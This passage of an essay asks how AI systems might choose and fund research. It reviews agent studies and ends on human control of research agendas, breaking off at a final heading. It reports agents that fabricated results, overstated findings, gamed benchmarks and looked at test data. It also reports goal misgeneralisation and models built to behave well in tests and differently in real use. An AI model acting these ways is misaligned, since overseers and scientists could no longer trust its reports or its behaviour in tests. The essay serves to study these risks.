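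Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 possible papers in five theoretical areas, including 22 complete drafts. Twenty-two of the 45 were about optimisation problems that combine whole-number variables with nonlinear relationships. Another 15 were about quantum methods for optimisation, and the remaining eight covered thermodynamics, transport theory and how particles clump together. The researchers picked the five areas and decided when to start and stop each run, so an effective number of fields calculated from these figures would mostly reflect the researchers' choices.

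Within those areas, the agents often worked on questions that others had already marked as open. One draft disproves a published conjecture, another resolves three more, and a third answers questions about the pooling problem, which involves blending materials from different sources. Other drafts tighten known bounds or classify how hard a problem is. Agents also checked existing work and found two faults in a published analysis of a quantum algorithm. Gusev and Bernal Neira judged most of the output to be solid work of ordinary importance. They had found no major scientific error in what they had checked, but expected a full review to take months.

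This is fairly broad work for about $800 a month in subscriptions, or more than $15,000 at metered prices. The agents did not just repeat one method or try to raise a single score. But they were told to make progress in optimisation theory, on the assumption that the field was worth funding, so we can't tell from this work whether they would have chosen it over malaria.

Gusev and Bernal Neira asked agents to propose laboratory experiments in catalysis instead of producing finished results. The agents considered more than thirty directions and ranked four programmes as the best. Nobody has run the experiments, so it is too early to tell whether the ranking was good. Still, this is one of the few cases in which agents compared many projects before recommending where to put effort.

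Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe an Anthropic experiment from August 2026. An employee without mathematical training told an unreleased Claude model to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and left every mathematical decision to it. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from a previous best of about 42%. The fixed goal led the model to try many approaches and then settle for a valuable partial result, as a sensible human mathematician might.

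*Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports further good results from agents that chose their own directions. The agents came from several model families and shared a goal, but had no central coordinator. Across 12 construction problems and two further case studies, they obtained new results on five problems. One was a way to arrange 604 equal spheres in eleven dimensions so that they all touch a central one. The agents also wrote theorems to explain why their constructions worked, so they pursued understanding as well as records when free to choose.

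### A research loop with one person's taste

An agent that can measure its progress may keep making small improvements to its best result. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. They used agents to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk around obstacles. Their first system proposed and tested experiments on its own, but it drifted towards refining the current best settings.

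They then built a new system with two main changes. Before each experiment, the agents had to record a prediction and the result that would prove it wrong, and they couldn't alter this record afterwards. The researchers also added kkanbu, a database of one scientist's research preferences, which agents could consult at four points, such as when choosing the next experiment. To find out what the preferences contributed, they ran the new system twice across eleven lines of research, once with kkanbu and once without.

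Neither version drifted. Each disproved roughly three-quarters of its own hypotheses, and the version without kkanbu trained the best robot controller. The new structure, including its fixed records, therefore seems to have stopped the drift, although the researchers didn't run an equally controlled comparison of the old and new systems.

The scientist's taste changed which experiments the agents ran. Only the version with kkanbu explored test-time adaptation, which adjusts a robot's behaviour during use instead of retraining it. That version also applied lessons from one line of research to others, while the version without kkanbu had to rediscover them.

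These benefits did not produce a better controller. A system that cared only about the score would have had no reason to consult kkanbu, but a scientist who valued a wider search might have thought it worth the effort. The same disagreement could arise over the 100 units. There, it would also be a problem that kkanbu represents one person's preferences, since a public budget has to serve many people.

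### Reused ideas and first attempts

Agents may stick to familiar ideas because they can't do much with new ones. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested whether agents could invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with those of a human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the method, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew about the method, so their scores can't show whether they could have invented it.

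Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% against Epoch's standards for people. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. None of the six models tested in November fully met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

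*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar problem with first attempts. In trial runs, agents committed to an approach too early, so the study required them to explore for 48 hours before they started writing a paper, unless another agent judged sooner that they had explored enough. Even with this rule, the agents settled on unpromising approaches too quickly. Experts rejected both final papers, though they found a few of the minor results interesting.

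Giving agents a good direction doesn't guarantee good research either. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for continuing their own work and conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

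In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose the questions and wrote the five resulting studies. Across ten AI-written reviews, the studies averaged 4.4 for correctness but only 2.9 for novelty and 2.7 for generality. A research budget spent entirely on correct answers to small questions would be unlikely to open up a new field, though such answers are much better than false answers to large questions.

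### Training data, scores or ability?

This caution could have three causes. Models learn from much the same published literature, so they may share an idea of what a reasonable project looks like. Agents may also follow whatever score they can see, or lack the ability to recognise and carry out a more unusual project. All three could be true at once, but they need different remedies.

Training data could explain why models from different companies converge. It could also explain why they propose few null hypotheses, since scientists publish successful results more readily than failures. Another possible cause is that developers train models to give answers people prefer, which might make the models less likely to predict that an idea will fail. Bao and colleagues tested this with base models, which haven't had that later training. Base models didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses,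 so the published literature is the better explanation for the shortage.

Preference training may still reduce variety in other ways. Bisht and colleagues cite experiments in which it made models' answers less diverse, and they argue that raters tend to share the views already common in the literature. But training data and preference training can't fully explain narrow ideas, because reasoning models go through both, and Bao and colleagues found that these models' hypotheses were as varied as the human authors'.

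If missing data is the problem, records of failed experiments could help. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which chemists trained a machine-learning model partly on unpublished failed experiments. The model chose conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. A funder could collect such records fairly cheaply by requiring the laboratories it supports to submit them.

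The best evidence that scores influence agents comes from the society of agents, where agents crowded together when they could see one another's scores, even though their training data and abilities hadn't changed. The robot experiment is weaker evidence for this, because new rules about recording predictions seem to have stopped the drift without any change to the score. Principals could respond in simple ways, such as hiding scores early in a project or giving full credit for a well-run study that finds nothing.

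Lack of ability is the most likely reason the agents fabricated results and failed to match the human training method. They had clear instructions in those tests and would have scored better if they had succeeded. Lack of ability may also explain some of their reliance on first attempts, since an agent that can't tell a promising approach from a poor one gains little from comparing ten.

This explanation is the most likely to go out of date. In 2024, an early system called the AI Scientist needed a person to write a template for each experiment, but its 2025 version didn't. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, Gusev and Bernal Neira report scores of 10% for Claude Opus 4.8, 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65% for GPT-6 Astra. The experts in the study with the exploration period rejected papers written by Opus 4.8. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, which describes three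 failures in four attempts at autonomous research, used even older models. Its account of agents losing track of long projects is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

Better software around a model can also help. Google's ScientistTwo used Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, and reviewers judged its papers about as good as accepted human ones. However, a program could score its tasks, unlike the open-ended questions that the other agent failed on. The improvement is therefore more encouraging for a system that has to find a better malaria drug than for one that has to decide whether an observatory is worth building.

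Models have clearly outgrown some older weaknesses. They can now prove research-level theorems, and reasoning models no longer tend to give near-identical hypotheses. Reusing existing ideas is less likely to be a problem only of old models, since Hong still observed it in November 2026. Greater ability might not solve it either. GPT-5.4 was the most capable of the five models in Tang and Yang's study, yet its ideas were the least varied compared with human papers. That study came out in May, before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Repeating it with those models would be a good test of whether the range of ideas widens as models improve.

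## Can anyone predict what such a system would choose?

The experiments so far have tested particular models in fields that people picked. The system with 100 units would be more capable and would have to compare whole fields, so predicting its budget means going well beyond those results. Nobody can predict the budget in detail, but some broad predictions are more reliable than others.

### Forecasting a better player

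The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that writers who try to imagine such minds face "an opaque wall across the future".

Yudkowsky makes the point more precisely with chess. *Vingean uncertainty* explains that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore couldn't know its moves in advance. But they knew it would try to win, so they could predict the result of a game better than the moves that led to it.

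Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5% chance. That forecast would be exactly right for a program that picked moves at random, yet you would expect to do far better against that program than against Deep Blue. Similarly, you might have no idea which of 20 fields a capable system would favour, but still expect it to add more healthy years than a lottery would.

The comparison also affects how people should react to surprises. A strange move is probably better than it looks if Deep Blue made it, and probably just bad if the random program did. If a system gave 15 units to the study of lichens, it might have found a use for them that nobody else had, or it might be bad at choosing what to fund.

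Suppose the system's principals are 80% sure it is good at its job, and that good systems make such odd grants 10% of the time and poor ones 40% of the time. After the lichen grant, they should be only 50% sure. If they had started at 99%, they would still be 96% sure. Deep Blue could earn that kind of trust by winning games, but a research funder might need decades to build a similar record.

Vinge's point also applies less to broad forecasts than to exact ones. A mediocre chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next ten moves but can predict that it will probably castle. Whether a system would spend anything on basic research is a similarly broad question. The answer still depends on what the system is trying to achieve, which was obvious for Deep Blue but may not be for a trained model.

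### When a system learns a different goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They trained an agent by rewarding it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

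"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, so the reward couldn't determine which goal the agent learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that this problem can arise when the training environment fits more than one goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, but the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate.

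*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its developers reward the right thing. This differs from the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, in which the machine pursues exactly the objective it has, but that objective leaves out some values. Suppose developers reward a model for budgets that improve health, and all the best budgets in its training happen to look like those of existing health agencies. The model might learn to improve health or to imitate health agencies, and nobody would know which until the two goals required different budgets.

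The mistake could lead to more basic research as well as less. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. A system that learned to seek discoveries because they led to treatments might likewise keep seeking them after they stopped helping patients.

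The length of training tasks can also affect what a system chooses. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a game where shields protected it from monsters. Its training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after most of the monsters had gone, and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. An agent trained on 100-step games didn't have this problem. Developers who trained a funding system on projects lasting a few weeks would have reason to worry about how it would manage a budget over 30 years.

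These are small agents in simple games, and language models learn about goals from text as well as rewards. But the problem could in principle arise outside games, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of general-purpose AI cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave.

### Would it pursue one goal at all?

Most of the theory about how the system would allocate the 100 units treats it as an optimiser, which picks whatever budget best serves some goal. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, argue that a system able to do major scientific projects would behave roughly like that, and they call such a system approximately consequentialist. Nobody knows the steps that lead to a cure for cancer, so people have to define the task by its outcome. The obstacles will be new and varied,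 so the system can't rely on a practised routine and has to choose actions because they lead to the outcome.

They also argue that rewarding behaviour is a very imprecise way to set a goal, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. If they are right about both, the system would competently pursue some outcome, but its principals couldn't be sure which one. Knowing that it was an optimiser would then give them only limited help in predicting how it would spend its budget.

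One reply is that a system can be good at pursuing goals without pursuing the same goal everywhere. A barrister may fight hard for one client and later for that client's rival. A research system could work hard on malaria in one project and on telescopes in another, without a consistent standard for how many malaria treatments a telescope is worth. The way it divided a budget might then depend on how someone worded the request.

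A defender of Barnett and Gillen could answer that conflicting goals waste effort, so a system that runs long projects would have reason to remove the conflicts. That is convincing for conflicts within a single project, since a system that cancelled a ten-year trial in year three would achieve little. But a system could cure a cancer without ever deciding what cosmology is worth. Barnett and Gillen also say their argument doesn't need a system that is "optimally goal-directed" in every situation, so it allows some inconsistency.

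An AI agent can reliably achieve its goal and still be influenced by things irrelevant to it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a target succeeded every time, but objects that looked like goals and served no purpose also influenced its behaviour. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate things like keys with progress in games. A funding system could similarly associate particle physics, for example, with important science, and this might affect its budget whatever its stated goal.

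### One or two sentences in the instructions

If a system has no settled ranking of fields, small changes in its instructions could have large effects. Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University saw signs of this while developing the system described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. Over 13 trial runs, Fujimura changed the one or two sentences that set the research area and recorded which questions the agent considered.

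| What the instructions said | Model | Questions the agent considered | Study it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 19 on AI behaviour or research practice | Whether AI agents check results less when they support a hypothesis |
| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | GPT-6.1 Sol | 11 of 15 on computer systems | A method of retrieving documents |
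| Any field, with a suggestion to work on societal problems using open data | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 of 15 on societal problems | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water |

The last two rows differ strikingly even though the model and its working environment were the same, but these were not controlled comparisons. The version with the suggestion also named new readers and told the agent not to take topics from the limits on its own computing resources. The agent had taken such topics in an earlier run, where 7 of its 15 questions were about compression, storage and similar matters. Fujimura never removed the field without adding the suggestion, so nobody knows what the agent would have chosen with neither.

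An agent that proposes societal problems after a suggestion to do so is reasonably following instructions. "Improve human lives" contains no such suggestion, so other sentences in the instructions might determine much of the budget, which makes the agent's choices hard to predict. For example, naming the health ministry as the reader could be enough to push money towards medicine.

The results were more predictable when the instructions stayed much the same. Two consecutive runs with nearly identical settings for the area produced seven matching questions, although neither agent could see the other's work. The five final runs used fixed instructions. Every agent in them listed AlphaEarth, a model that turns satellite images into data for mapping, and four chose a study that used it. Someone who had seen the first few of these runs could have made a good guess about the next.

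### What forecasters can still say

Some forecasts need little knowledge of a particular model. A competent system with a long-term goal would probably fund some information-gathering, and one with a short horizon should turn down programmes whose benefits come late. But a model that funds physics out of habit might do so whatever its horizon.

Forecasts are more reliable close to situations that someone has already tested. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find particular coloured shapes in mazes, then gave each agent pairs of objects to choose between, many of them unfamiliar. They summarised an agent's preferences by giving every object a score. The probability that the agent goes to object A instead of object B is then

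1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If object A scores one point more than object B, the agent should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than object C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. If a model's preferences among research fields were as consistent, a tester could ask about some pairs of fields and predict its choices for the rest.

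Brown and Young also predicted preferences from an agent's training history. When they trained an agent on one object and then another, the agent often kept its preferences from the first stage. A method fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. This suggests that goals learned in training can be partly predicted, but the evidence comes from one type of agent in simple mazes. Language models go through more stages of training, and outsiders rarely know the details.

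### A test with 900 budgets

A direct way to improve these forecasts would be to ask models to divide the money. A tester could give five models each of three goals: increase healthy years, improve human lives, or both improve human lives and add to human understanding. Each goal could be tested over horizons of 10, 50 and 100 years. Repeating every combination 20 times would produce 900 budgets.

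Each model would receive 100 units and the same menu of ten fields, each with two programmes, one with a named application and one without. In ecology, these might be a survey of mosquito habitats to guide malaria control and a survey of life in deep-sea sediments. The descriptions should be equally long and detailed, and their order should change at random. The tester could write each goal in four ways and use each version for five of the 20 repeats, to separate the effect of the goal from that of its wording.

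Two numbers would summarise each budget: the effective number of fields, and the share for programmes with no named application. Suppose a model gives 40 units to vaccine trials, 20 to cell biology with no named application, 20 to crop disease and 20 to number theory. Vaccine trials and cell biology both count as medicine, so medicine has 60 units and the other two fields have 20 each. The entropy is then 0.95 nats, and the effective number of fields is e^0.95, or about 2.6. The share with no named application is 40%. An even split over the whole menu would give an effective number of 10 and a share of 50%.

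The tester should calculate the effective number for each budget before averaging. If a model put all its money into one field each time, but chose each of the ten fields twice over 20 repeats, its average budget would look perfectly diverse even though every actual budget had an effective number of 1.

The invented results below show the average percentage that three models might give to work with no named application.

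| Model | Healthy years, 10-year horizon | Healthy years, 100-year horizon | Lives and understanding, 10-year horizon | Lives and understanding, 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Model A spends more on broad basic research when later benefits count, so it seems to treat that research partly as an investment. Model B's budget stays the same whatever the goal or time horizon, perhaps because it has learned what human budgets usually look like. Model C takes the direct path unless the goal mentions understanding, as people who worry about values being left out of an AI's goal would expect. Its budget for the middle goal, "improve human lives", would show whether it treats understanding as part of a good life.

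Model A might only have learned that people associate long horizons with basic research. To check, the tester could add the 10-unit programme described earlier, which might make the whole budget more productive from year 15. With no discounting, a system that calculates the benefits should fund the programme at a 50-year horizon and reject it at a 10-year one. If the tester delayed the benefits until year 60, the system should reject it at 50 years too.

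Other patterns would suggest that choices are harder to predict. If four versions of the same goal led to budgets that differed as much as budgets for separate goals, the stated goal would be a poor guide to spending. If the five models differed more from one another than any one model did across goals and horizons, principals would need to test the exact model they planned to use.

The second pattern is quite likely. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared how people and five models chose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using a single solution or performed surprisingly badly. The patterns differed between models but varied little between runs of the same model. If the 20 repeats in the budget test were almost identical,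 the 900 budgets would contain little more information than 45, and adding models would be more useful than adding repeats.

If budgets did vary between repeats, 20 repeats would be useful. For example, if the share for work with no named application typically varied by 10 percentage points, a difference of more than about 6 points between two horizons, for the same model and goal, would be unlikely to arise by chance.

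### From stated budgets to real spending

A model that divides imaginary money might behave differently with real money. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, cite extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. They also built a small model whose behaviour depended on such a difference. They first taught it to imitate a character called "Alice", who answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and another called "Bob", who did the reverse.

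The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B, which were otherwise identical. In another version, training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model's work on those tasks, but it underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027.

These results show that a model can behave well in every test and differently elsewhere without losing any ability. In a funding system, the label could be anything that distinguishes a real grant from an exercise, such as a bank account number. Barzdukas and colleagues designed these failures, so the results don't show how often they occur naturally.

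A tester could reduce this problem by telling the models truthfully that one of the 900 budgets, drawn at random, would receive real money. The models might not believe it, and one round of spending would still leave out much of a real funder's job, such as seeing results, hearing from disappointed applicants and revising the budget every year. A smaller trial with real computing time, lasting several months, would be closer to the real job, although it couldn't show how a system would react to a discovery that took 15 years.

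Results may not carry over to later models either. Brown and Young found that early preferences persist, which gives some reason to expect similar budgets from two models that share most of their training. There is less reason to expect them from a model trained from scratch with different data and rewards. Developers could repeat the test for every release, since 900 short answers would cost little. They would have to keep the menu private, because a model trained on published answers might learn to produce a budget that looked good in the test.

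A more capable model could also change what the second score means, because it may fund work for applications the tester doesn't know about. As with the expedition to the deep-sea vent, it could seem to fund work with no application in mind while staying on the direct path. The tester could ask the model for its reasons, but would then have to judge whether they had really determined the budget.

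## Who should decide what is researched

People who can't predict how a system would spend its 100 units can still limit what it decides. Control of research consists of choosing the questions, dividing the budget, doing the work and judging the results. People can hand over one of these powers and keep the others. A system that ran every experiment but chose none would have less influence over which fields survive than one that only divided the money.

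### Who holds the four powers now

With an ordinary public grant, scientists choose the questions and do the work, an agency divides the money, and other scientists judge the proposals and results. AI now has a part in most of these tasks, but people have handed some of them over faster than others.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, classified more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists looking for a new direction often asked the model what to investigate. When they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the study, about 23% of messages about ideas asked ChatGPT to propose a research question, 36% asked it to improve an existing idea, and 35% gave it a specific question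 to help with. The scientists had all joined a ChatGPT programme for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

More than a quarter of them also used AI to assess manuscripts (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*), although many journals restrict or ban this in peer review. Demand for such help is likely to grow. In a survey of over 600 scientists (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*), respondents reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output. When scientists have more ideas than they can test, choosing which ones to test matters more than coming up with them, and so does the person who makes that choice.

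Tests of AI research agents give a good reason not to let one system both do the work and judge it. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes tests in which two agents picked easy benchmarks, looked at test data during training, misused metrics and selected results after seeing them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* cites the finding that such faults are far easier to detect in an agent's logs and code than in its finished paper. An outside judge therefore needs the logs and code as well as the paper.

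| Arrangement | Questions | Budget | Work | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public grant | Scientists | Agency, with reviewers | Scientists | Other scientists |
| The society of 936 agents | People set topics, agents chose studies | People | Agents | Agents |
| Fujimura's final runs | A person set the area, the agent chose the question | A person set limits on time, storage and spending | Agents | Models from other families |

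In all three rows, people still control the budget. Google DeepMind's agents, which allocate part of the laboratory's computing, are an exception.

### The case for handing over the agenda

People don't choose research especially well. Reviewers turned down Slamon's breast cancer therapy several times, and the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study preferred hypotheses that resembled their own earlier work. A model could read the research in every field and compare thousands of proposals, and it would have no career to protect. It could also survey millions of patients about what they want, which few funders do.

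Delays in research also do harm. If a treatment would prevent 50,000 deaths a year and an AI-run agenda would deliver it four years sooner, keeping people in charge of the agenda would mean 200,000 more deaths. Anyone who favors human control has to explain why it would be worth those deaths.

Models are also improving. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that newer models wrote much better papers, and that more computing power for experiments improved the papers further. But an automated reviewer scored those papers, and writing better machine learning papers doesn't show that a model can choose well between ecology and malaria. In November, Epoch's staff still found that models had trouble picking out the most important findings in a single project.

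AI models may learn to judge research more like experts do. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports on the same survey of scientists as Bao and colleagues. Leading models agreed only weakly with the experts, but a small model trained on the experts' ratings did up to 27% better and was about as consistent with them as human peer reviewers are. Such a model could plausibly assist an overworked funder. But it may also have learned the experts' preference for familiar ideas, and a funder that relied on it would then repeat that bias at a much larger scale.

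### Letting models propose and people approve

Many designers prefer to divide the decisions between people and AI. *HLER* (2026) describes a system for economic research in which agents do the routine work, while people select the hypotheses, check intermediate results and decide whether to put more work into a manuscript. *Agon* (2026) runs many projects in parallel under the slogan "machines scale, humans steer". *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends "graded autonomy", in which systems complete whole cycles of research quickly but remain tied to human priorities.

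Human knowledge can improve the proposals as well as filter them. Ai2, an AI research institute, worked with researchers at Providence on a tool called AutoDiscovery. Some of the tool's hypotheses looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until the researchers added what they knew.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026) give the fullest defence of human approval in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists, so better models wouldn't refute their argument. They would let AI aggregate the public's preferences and propose research agendas. But they think people form their values partly by deliberating, so a correct prediction of what people would choose can't replace the choice, just as a perfect election forecast couldn't replace the vote.

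The comparison is persuasive for large decisions, such as whether to close a country's observatories, but less so for the many grants that no citizen ever discusses. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate routine choices, as long as they set the standards, can give reasons for what they adopt, and keep real authority to reject proposals. They would divide that authority, with affected communities setting the goals and priorities of research and researchers judging hypotheses and methods.

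Heidari and Mohseni also answer the objection about lost lives. Doctors could use an AI-discovered treatment as soon as trials showed it worked, while scientists went on trying to explain it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation, and still use lithium without one. In an emergency, Heidari and Mohseni would sometimes put speed first. They admit that money spent on explaining a treatment that works can't go towards finding the next one.

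Approval can become a formality, though. If a model generates 4,000 proposals and shows its principals the 20 it ranks highest, it has already rejected 99.5% of them. Reading all 4,000 at 15 minutes each would take 1,000 hours. Proposals from neglected fields are likely to be among those nobody sees. Principals could reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the rejected proposals, or by asking for the best proposal from each field, even when its score is low.

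### Keeping the agenda human

In *Please, don't automate science!*, Julian Togelius (2025) objects to replacing scientists at all. He is an AI researcher who works on the kind of methods that others use to automate science. In December 2025 he attended a panel at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, where the speakers discussed replacing people at every stage of research. He stood up and called this evil because it would take away an activity that the young researchers in the room loved and that gave their lives meaning.

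A panellist asked Togelius whether he would put the joy of doing science above a cure for cancer. He answered that people would cure cancer eventually, and that a faster cure would not be worth it if people could never do science again. He accepts "weak" automation, in which people keep important roles, and opposes "strong" automation, which makes them redundant. Another panellist suggested that people could do science as a hobby, as they still play chess. Togelius found this unsatisfying because advancing human knowledge matters to him in a way that a game doesn't.

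*In defence of the human agency* (2025), a forum post published 11 days later, takes his side. Its author compares "curing cancer" with "think of the children", a phrase used to end arguments, and warns that humans could become well-kept pets. Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that saving people from cancer is a real goal, not a pretext. Another would respect someone who accepted a higher risk of cancer for the sake of a meaningful life, but didn't want that choice imposed on everyone else. A third noted that most people never get to do cancer research, so for them the disease is only a danger.

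That last comment is the hardest for Togelius to answer. Scientists are a small part of the population, and patients would be worse off so that scientists could keep their sense of purpose. His argument is stronger when he says that humans should be in charge of their own progress, because this concerns everyone. Heidari and Mohseni argue something similar, but their reasons apply mainly to choosing questions and judging results, while Togelius also wants people to keep doing the research. If machines could do the same research better, human scientists would be in the position of chess players, so setting aside 10 of the 100 units for them wouldn't satisfy him.

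In *Making AI Political*, posted later that month, Togelius suggests more practical measures. Laws could require a human decision-maker in certain roles, hold that person responsible for the outcome, and require them to have a licence to ensure they understand the process. A research funder could adopt all three without banning AI from the laboratory.

### Where 17 scientists would draw the line

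Working scientists disagree about which powers to keep for themselves. Ai2 interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. Many welcomed help with large datasets, code and paperwork, which would leave more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas. The group was divided between excitement about faster progress and deep concern about the future role of scientists.

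EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that the scientists interviewed did not agree on where to limit AI's role in research. One biologist refused to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some liked AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness when AI reviewed someone else's unpublished work.

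A political scientist warned that developers' restrictions on what their models will discuss might obstruct studies of political violence or human rights abuses. If an AI system did most research, a safety rule written for ordinary users could shrink a whole field without anyone deciding to cut its funding.

Ai2 concluded that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how to evaluate them. Ai2 found its 17 interviewees through a network it had built in earlier surveys, so the interviews can't show how common any opinion is. They do suggest that few people would be happy with one rule for every field.

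### A reserved share and a lottery

The simplest way to protect breadth, following Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice, is to reserve 10 of the 100 units for undirected work and have a separate panel award them. In the earlier example with square-root returns, moving 10 units away from health lowers the health score by only about 5%. The evidence for such a reserve is indirect and comes mainly from the better results of biologists with long, flexible funding.

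A reserve guarantees money for undirected research, but it doesn't guarantee that the budget as a whole is varied. If 90 units go to malaria and 10 to number theory, the effective number of fields is about 1.4. Dividing the 10 units equally among ten fields raises it only to 1.7. The label "undirected" is also easy to abuse. A system with a health goal would have reason to fill the reserve with immunology that was nearly ready for use, so someone else has to decide what qualifies.

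A lottery can help a funder choose among proposals of similar quality, which reviewers can't reliably rank. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and can support 20. It funds the top 10, rejects the bottom 70 and draws the other 10 winners at random from the 20 in between. If each score has a typical error of 5 points, a proposal that scores one point more than another has only about a 56% chance of being better, so the funder loses little by drawing lots.

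The lottery may fund a wider variety of research. Suppose 5 of the 20 middling proposals are unusual and reviewers always rank them slightly below the familiar ones. Strict ranking would fund none of them, while the lottery would fund 2.5 on average. But a proposal has to score fairly well to enter the draw. If the system judges cosmology by the healthy years it adds, every telescope proposal will be among the bottom 70 and excluded from the draw.

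### A system that asks first

Russell's idea that machines should remain uncertain about what people want has a mathematical form, called an assistance game. A person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine has to learn them from what the person says and does, which gives it a reason to ask before doing something the person might regret.

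Suppose the system is considering moving 10 units from ecology to clinical trials. It estimates a 70% chance that its principals would gain 6 units of value and a 30% chance that they would lose 8. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8, or 1.8. If it asks and the principals always answer correctly, it makes the change only when they would gain, which is worth 0.7 × 6, or 4.2.

Real principals make mistakes. If they give the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth

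4.2(1 − e) − 2.4e

which is more than 1.8 as long as *e* is below about 36%. The system's confidence matters even more. If it were 98% sure that the change was good, it would do better to ask only if its principals were wrong less than about 3% of the time.

Assistance games could therefore stop a system from closing a field whose value it was unsure of. They also make the omitted-values theorem less of a concern, because the objective can be revised. However, the case for them is mostly theoretical, and a trained model might be wrong but too confident to ask people what they want. The answer would also depend on whom it asked, since a health minister might agree to end research in deep-sea ecology and a marine biologist would not.

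### An AI that explains instead of acting

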